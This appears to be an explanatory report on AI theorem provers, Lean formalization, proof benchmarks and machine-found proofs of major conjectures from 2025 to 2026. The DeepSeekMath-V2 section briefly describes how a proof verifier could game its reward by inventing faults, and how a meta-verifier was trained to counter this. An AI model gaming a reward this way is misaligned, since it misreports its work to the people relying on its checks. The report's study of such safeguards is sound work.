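The second line looks like "there are primes p and q that add up to n". But the arrows mean "if", so it really states that there are numbers p and q such that, *if* both are prime, they add up to n. The proof chooses 0 for both. Since 0 isn't prime, the condition fails and the statement is true for a trivial reason. The correct translation replaces the arrows with the symbol for "and":

```lean
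∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
```

Lean accepts the first version because it is a valid proof of a useless theorem. The name `goldbach` has no effect on the check. A person who knows both Lean and the conjecture can spot this mistake quickly, but research statements often depend on long chains of definitions, and an error in any definition can change the meaning of the theorem.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine reviews of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, all with Lean proofs. They distinguish between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement that OpenAI advertises. Lean verifies only the proposition. People have to compare it with the published theorem and separately judge whether that theorem is as new and important as the announcement suggests.

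Public standards make the first comparison easier. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers proposes rules, with examples, for translating olympiad problems into Lean, partly out of dissatisfaction with the lack of documented rules. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) is a benchmark for reviewing whether Lean projects match the intended mathematics.

### What written proofs have going for them

Natural-language systems avoid the translation problem, and Gemini also finished within the contest's time limit. Luong and Lockhart quote the IMO's president as saying that graders found Gemini's solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". A reader could check both the result and the reasoning in one document.

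Models can do some of the reading of AI-written proofs, which partly answers the usual objection that people can't read them fast enough. In July 2025, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reported solutions to five of the six IMO problems by existing language models that repeatedly checked and revised their proofs. The paper still acknowledges that formal proofs have the advantage of guaranteed correctness.

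In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check written proofs. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The team then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, rewarding it more the closer its prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

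The verifier could still earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the faults. The team therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. With this addition, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed just as accurate.

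Next, the team trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the honesty and accuracy of the self-assessment for 24%. In the clearest cases, the rewards work out as follows:

| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Correctly gives it full marks | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| Fundamentally flawed | Gives it full marks | 0 |
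| Fundamentally flawed | Gives it 0 and identifies the real flaws | 0.24 |

A model that can't solve a problem therefore does better by admitting it, and does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before it answers. As the proof-writing model improved, the team labelled new proofs using many runs of the verifier and meta-verifier, then trained a better verifier on them. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labelling.

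For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It revises the best ones to fix the faults it finds, and stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 checks. On the IMO 2025 problems it solved Problems 1 to 5, worth 35 points, and mathematicians assessed the final proofs. On the 2024 Putnam contest it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The IMO result isn't directly comparable with the July runs, because Shao and colleagues published it in November, when solutions had been online for months.

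DeepSeekMath-V2 weakens the claim that only formal proofs can provide a useful training signal, but it doesn't offer the same guarantee as a formal proof. In these tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so all 64 checks could miss the same error, much as every chatbot Riehl asked made the same mistake. Lean needs to check a proof only once, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument sounds.

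Human reviewers make mistakes too. One reviewer of OpenAI's August results found what looked like an error in a proof about quantum games. Sienicki and Sienicki report that software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the original, and the reviewers withdrew it.

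### Long proofs

Formal proofs can also be hard to read. Aristotle's proofs of Problems 1 and 5 run to about 96,000 and 98,000 characters, respectively. Justin Asher, a forum member, compared them with human-written Lean proofs of IMO problems and found that the longest human-written one had 47,000.

Myers, who wrote the two longest human proofs in Mathlib's collection, pointed out that the comparison is uneven. Reviewers had helped shorten his proofs, and he had moved generally useful lemmas into Mathlib itself. An AI system, however, has to include whatever the library lacks. He also found the 2025 proofs much more readable than AlphaProof's from 2024, and expected that shortening a proof would be easier for AI systems than discovering one.

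Later evidence supports the view that much of the length is unnecessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib. Intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Aryal also calculated how much each proof could be shortened by proving every repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible saving and Mathlib's 73%. OpenAI's proofs were longer mostly because they used automated tactics more heavily.

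### Proof without understanding

In September 2026 the argument about readability turned into one about the purpose of mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that carries a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI proved that it doesn't, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that its speed grows without limit. Without this force, the fluid would stay at rest. The result covers fluid in unlimited space and in a repeating box, which are statements C and D of the official problem.

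About 10,000 AI agents found the Navier-Stokes proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean.

Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, objected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that no human was publicly known to have read the whole proof. He distinguishes a certificate, which makes a statement certain, from a demonstration, which shows a person why it is true. For three centuries mathematicians could hardly get one without the other. He argues that if they now rely on certificates alone, they will accept theorems on the authority of a program and the company that owns the prover.

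Gamburd accepts the use of computers in proofs. In the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, a computer checked nearly 2,000 configurations, but people had devised the strategy and understood it. He worries most about future proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime. Training could easily produce them, because the reward depends on whether the checker accepts a proof, with no extra reward for readability. He wants mathematicians to withhold recognition from a result until someone understands it and can explain it to others.

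Defenders of such proofs reply that formal checking removes the need to trust the company. The Next Web notes that anyone can check the Lean files by machine, so readers don't have to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

The defenders have the better argument about trust, provided that people also check the Lean statement. Gamburd reports that an outsider had rebuilt the proof and audited its axioms by 17 September, but he knew of no independent confirmation that the Lean statements matched C and D. Confirming that is a far smaller job than reading the proof. The Lean statement for the repeating box is four lines long, plus the definitions it uses.

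Formal checking doesn't answer Gamburd's point about understanding, but people can still understand a formally checked proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related fluid equations with AI assistance, also had Lean-verified proofs. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

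Understanding can also come later. Aryal compares machine proofs to the observations of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which Johannes Kepler used years afterwards to work out the laws of planetary motion. A more direct example is one of OpenAI's August results, which constructs a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations can't approximate. Sienicki and Sienicki report that within six weeks other mathematicians had examined the proof's mechanism and used it to build new examples. For another of the ten proofs, a reviewer asked for major revisions because parts of the written argument were too compressed to check, although Lean had accepted the formal version.

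Gamburd anticipates the reply that mathematicians already rely on many theorems they have never checked. He answers that they can do so because anyone with the training could follow the argument if they wanted to. The Navier–Stokes proof still meets that standard, since he concedes that its 166 pages are readable in principle. His objection will apply fully only when a machine produces a proof that nobody can understand, however long they study it.

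## How has Harmonic fared against its rivals since IMO 2025?

Harmonic has turned Aristotle into a public tool that mathematicians use in their research, but Aristotle has lost its lead on benchmarks. In March 2026 it ranked first on ProofBench, a test of formal proofs in university-level mathematics. By 29 October it had fallen to fourteenth, behind one specialist rival and a dozen general-purpose models (Vals AI, *ProofBench*, 2026). In November an Anthropic mathematician and the company's general-purpose model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean.

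### What Aristotle has done since the IMO

In late 2025 Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported that a beta version of Aristotle had solved and formally verified several open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The announcement doesn't name the problems or describe what people contributed to the solutions. Erdős posed hundreds of problems that vary widely in difficulty, and some have had little attention, so the time a problem stayed open is weak evidence that it was hard.

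Verina is a benchmark from UC Berkeley and Meta for programs with proofs of correctness. According to the announcement, each entry in the version Harmonic used already contained a program and a specification of what the program's output must satisfy. Aristotle had to prove that the program always meets its specification, or that it sometimes doesn't. Despite the announcement's title, it didn't have to write any code.

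Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 claims and disproved 23. Harmonic counts both as successes, for a success rate of 96.8%. That is reasonable, because a false claim can't be proved, and a disproof shows the developer that either the program or the specification is wrong. For a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list, Aristotle used the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, in which 4 and 1 tie, to show that the program didn't meet its specification. Harmonic attributes this to the specification's poor handling of ties. The published proof ends with `native_decide`, so it also relies on Lean's compiler.

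In March 2026 Harmonic launched Aristotle Agent, which takes a problem in plain English, translates it into Lean and works on it for up to 24 hours, according to *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Touts Autonomous Mathematician as Harmonic Unveils Aristotle Agent*. Tenev called it "the world's first autonomous mathematician" and made it free "for now". Harmonic reported that the agent beat its closest competitor on ProofBench by 15%. The company could afford to give it away, having raised another $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion.

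The agent spares users the translation that Harmonic did by hand for IMO 2025, but they still have to check the result.

### A failure and a success

In *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lau (2026) tested Aristotle on the grasshopper problem, the last problem of IMO 2009. A grasshopper makes n jumps of different lengths to the right along a line with n − 1 forbidden points, none of which is the point where it finishes. The task is to prove that some order of the jumps avoids every forbidden point. Contestants averaged 0.168 points out of 7 on the problem.

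Suppose the jumps are 1, 2 and 4, and the forbidden points are 3 and 4. Jumping in that order, the grasshopper lands on 3. Swapping the last two jumps changes only the middle landing point, so the grasshopper lands on 1, 5 and 7, which are all safe.

Aristotle proved this fact about swaps in general, along with three other lemmas. It planned to pick the order of jumps whose safe landing points have the largest sum. If that order still hits a forbidden point, swapping the jump that led there with the next one must lead to another forbidden point, because otherwise the swap would give a larger sum. To finish, Aristotle needed to show that such swaps produce at least n different forbidden points, which is impossible when there are only n − 1. It never proved this, and after about eight hours it returned the main theorem with a `sorry` in place of the proof.

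The summary that came with the files listed the theorem as incomplete, but Lau warns that a user who checked only whether the file compiled could still be misled, since Lean accepts files that contain `sorry`. A single run can't show how often Aristotle fails. However, the missing step was a counting argument in combinatorics, the same area as the tiling problem that Aristotle failed to solve at IMO 2025.

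It did better on a research question in number theory. Choose three whole numbers, and add exactly h of them together, with repeats allowed. The aim is to make every total from 0 up to some n, with n as large as possible. If h is 2, the numbers 0, 1 and 3 give every total up to 4. So do −1, 1 and 2:

```
0 = −1 + 1
1 = −1 + 2
2 = 1 + 1
3 = 1 + 2
4 = 2 + 2
```

Alfred Stöhr found in 1955 that the largest possible n for sets without negative numbers is (h² + 6h + 1)/4, rounded down. Melvyn Nathanson asked in 2026 how sets with a negative number compare. Aristotle proved that their largest n is the same for every even h except 4, where it is 8 instead of 10, and that it is always smaller when h is odd.

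*Positivity and Negativity for h-Bases for n* (van Doorn, Monticone and Nathanson, 2026) followed in November. It credits Aristotle with finding the first proofs autonomously and verifying them in Lean. Van Doorn ran the system with Monticone, who works at Harmonic. Nathanson studied its arguments, used its chat interface to clarify them, and wrote new proofs that borrow some of its methods. His proof for odd h is about a page long. If h = 2m + 1, a tie would require h to divide a whole number between 1 and m, which is impossible because h is larger than m.

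This is a modest result, since the question was less than a year old and the proofs are elementary. Still, it shows that a mathematician can learn from a proof Aristotle found and improve on it.

### The specialist rivals

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) lists Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Axiom Math and Math Inc. as the startups that mathematicians are leaving academia to join. ByteDance has also stayed in the field.

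ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system that combines the two main approaches to formal proof. The prover can search Mathlib, run Python code and save each lemma as soon as Lean accepts it. For long proofs, one model writes the argument in prose and another turns it into a list of lemmas, which the prover tries to prove in parallel. If a lemma is too hard, the system breaks it into smaller ones. The system is closer to Aristotle's method than the first Seed-Prover was, since the lemmas now come from a prose proof.

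ByteDance's new version proved Problems 1 to 5 of IMO 2025 in 16.5 hours, while its predecessor had needed a week. But ByteDance published this result in December, five months after the contest, when solutions were widely available.

The Putnam contest of 6 December 2025 was a more recent test. Seed Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems in nine hours. Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved eight by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days, according to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The published times don't show which system was ahead after nine hours.

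Translating an argument into Lean took up much of that time. Axiom Math (2026) describes one problem whose informal proof was obvious but whose Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes. According to ByteDance, each line of ordinary mathematics usually becomes four to ten lines of Lean.

Axiom has since concentrated on research. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that by May 2026 five journals had accepted papers with AxiomProver's proofs, though people wrote the papers. In October, Axiom asked the system to formalize and improve a recent theorem on the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. The theorem showed that a positive proportion of numbers do so quickly, and AxiomProver found an explicit lower bound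 for that proportion on its own.

Some of Axiom's other Lean proofs depend on results from the literature that nobody has formalized. Axiom Math's *Selected publications* marks these proofs as conditional or as "assuming existing literature". Lean guarantees only that their conclusions follow from the published results, so an error in one of those results could make a conclusion wrong.

### PutnamBench and the answers

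PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, had 672 problems in Lean by August 2026. Its scores rose quickly:

| System | Date | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose coding agents | December 2025 | 220 |
| AlphaProof | December 2025 | 56.1% |
| Seed Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 |
| Aleph Prover | December 2025 | 75.8% |
| Aleph Prover | May 2026 | 99.4% |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | 672 |

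The figure for coding agents comes from G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* and combines several set-ups, the best of which found 213 proofs. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench* collected the other December scores. ByteDance describes its 580 problems as 88% of the benchmark, but they are 86% of the current 672.

Logical Intelligence, which makes Aleph Prover, reports in *Aleph prover* (2026) that the complete run cost $49,714, or about $74 a problem, and that the average proof took just over six hours. The company raised the budget for harder problems, and the most expensive one cost $1,469. Aleph's perfect score therefore doesn't mean that it can solve every Putnam problem cheaply.

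About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee et al., 2024) separates the answers from the theorem statements so that researchers can either supply or withhold them. Neither ByteDance nor Logical Intelligence says in its announcement which version it used. G-Research's agents worked in a folder called "solutions_replaced_new", which suggests that their statements already contained the answers. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that any of these systems found the answers itself.

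### Harder tests for provers

Now that a system has achieved a perfect score on PutnamBench, lean-eval, a public leaderboard run by the Lean community, is better for comparing specialist systems. Most of its problems are known theorems that are hard to formalize, and it accepts a solution only after an automatic check.

The lead has changed several times. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* shows Aleph with 31 of 60 problems, Harmonic's Aristotle with 27, and Claude Opus 4.7, with human guidance, with 19. In a later version of the Lean leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover was first with 45. AxiomProver has since taken the lead, and the Lean community now credits it with 264. Its solutions include a Lean proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a hard geometry problem that Wang and Zahl had already proved on paper.

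Aristotle is at a disadvantage here. The maintainer used it to screen problems and usually dropped any it could solve in a single query, so the remaining problems are mostly ones it had already failed once. The maintainer did not screen problems this way with its rivals. Aristotle's narrow deficit in May is therefore poor evidence that Aleph was the better prover.

On other tests the gap was wider. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) gives Aleph 94% and Aristotle 69% on VeriSoftBench, which tests proofs about real software. On 41 research-level theorems from MathArena, Aleph solved 14 and Aristotle seven. Logical Intelligence is a rival and chose these comparisons, but it took the figures from public leaderboards. Harmonic also has reason to worry about general-purpose models, because two of them, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, tied with Aristotle on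 the MathArena theorems.

### IMO 2026

RedNote's dots-note-3.0 solved all six problems and scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, which ended in Shanghai on 20 July. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that this was the first perfect score by an AI model. RedNote, a Chinese social media company, is developing three models for different uses and budgets, and dots-note-3.0 is the lightest. A year earlier, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Harmonic had all failed to solve Problem 6.

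Harmonic doesn't appear to have published a score for IMO 2026. Its product page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*, still advertises "the reasoning that earned IMO gold", which refers to 2025. This leaves no recent IMO result to compare with RedNote's, though it doesn't show that Aristotle would have done badly.

### General-purpose models that write Lean

In December 2025 general-purpose coding agents solved about a third of PutnamBench, far fewer than the best specialists. By October 2026 general-purpose models were at the top of ProofBench. Its 100 private problems come mostly from graduate exams and textbooks, and experts wrote and reviewed the Lean statements by hand. These are some of the results:

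| System | Type | Problems proved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General-purpose | 100 | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose | 100 | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph Prover | Specialist | 100 | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | 99 | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| Kimi K3 | General-purpose | 87 | $1.65 | 34 min 31 s |
| Aristotle | Specialist | 86 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

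Vals AI tested Aristotle under different conditions, most of which should have helped it. Aristotle could write separate lemmas, while the general-purpose models had to fit everything into one proof within 40 turns. It also had web access, which Vals AI couldn't switch off and the other systems didn't have. It solved 46 of the 60 problems where it searched the web and all 40 where it didn't, probably because it searched mainly when a problem was hard.

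In one impressive proof, Aristotle built about 450 lines of supporting theory before proving a theorem from a standard algebraic geometry textbook. The theorem describes how the dimension of a shape falls when a surface cuts through it. Aleph failed on this problem with a $75 budget and solved it only after Logical Intelligence asked for a second run with a higher limit. Three Claude models now have perfect scores, so Vals AI's note that no language model has solved the problem must be out of date. Vals AI gives no date for Aristotle's run, and a newer version might do better.

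The strongest evidence for general-purpose models comes from research. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread out as evenly as possible.

In October 2026 Axiom Math proved a partial version, showing that no zeros lie in a band of width 1/32 along the edge of the region where they could be. This holds for a family of related functions, one for each number field (a number system that extends the fractions). AxiomProver verified the proof in Lean, and the next day the mathematician Manjul Bhargava used the result to make progress on another old conjecture.

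On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, about 28 times as long as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

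The proof was too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed both versions and confirmed that the proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to the zeta function.

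The hypothesis was well suited to this kind of checking because Mathlib already defines the zeta function. The statement is therefore short, and people can easily confirm that it expresses the hypothesis correctly. Many research results are harder to state. Kevin Buzzard noted in December 2025 that Mathlib had only just reached the point where he could state the main theorem of his 30-year-old PhD thesis, and was still far from the intermediate results (Zheng, 2025, *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*).

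Claude's success shows that finding a major proof and writing it in Lean no longer requires a model built for that purpose. Axiom's work is still not redundant, because the October result applies to number fields that the proof for Dirichlet L-functions doesn't cover. In December, Axiom listed a new paper on the extended Riemann hypothesis for one large class of those fields.

### What a specialist prover still offers

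Specialized provers no longer have a clear advantage in cost or speed. On ProofBench, Aleph matched Claude Sonnet 5.5's score but cost about 17 times as much and took three times as long. Aristotle may still be the cheapest option for those who can use it free, but Harmonic has promised free access only "for now". Aristotle can also take hours on a hard problem.

Harmonic has a better case on ease of use. A mathematician can give Aristotle a question in English or let it work inside an existing Lean project, without building the surrounding software. The lean-eval maintainer calls free access to Aristotle a "public service", but also thanks Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, for helping to prepare problems. Harmonic reports that leaders of large formalization projects increasingly accept Aristotle's code without changes, but it gives no figures. General-purpose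 agents can edit Lean projects too.

Specialists have also been useful for checking other people's work. While solving PutnamBench, Aleph found 28 Lean statements that didn't match the English problems, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections. Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to a claim in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is part of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is safe because other proofs of the theorem still stand, and Axiom wrote a new proof that avoids the mistake. However, neither company tested whether a general-purpose model would have found the same errors.

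AxiomProver's lead on lean-eval is the best sign that specialist provers can still beat general-purpose models on very hard formalization. The two categories also overlap, because Logical Intelligence used ChatGPT models for some of its research and training. Better general-purpose models can therefore improve specialist provers too.

Harmonic now markets Aristotle mainly for proving that software is correct. Its result on the Verina benchmark supports that choice, but Aleph has since scored 100%. On VeriSoftBench in May, Aristotle was only four percentage points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced.
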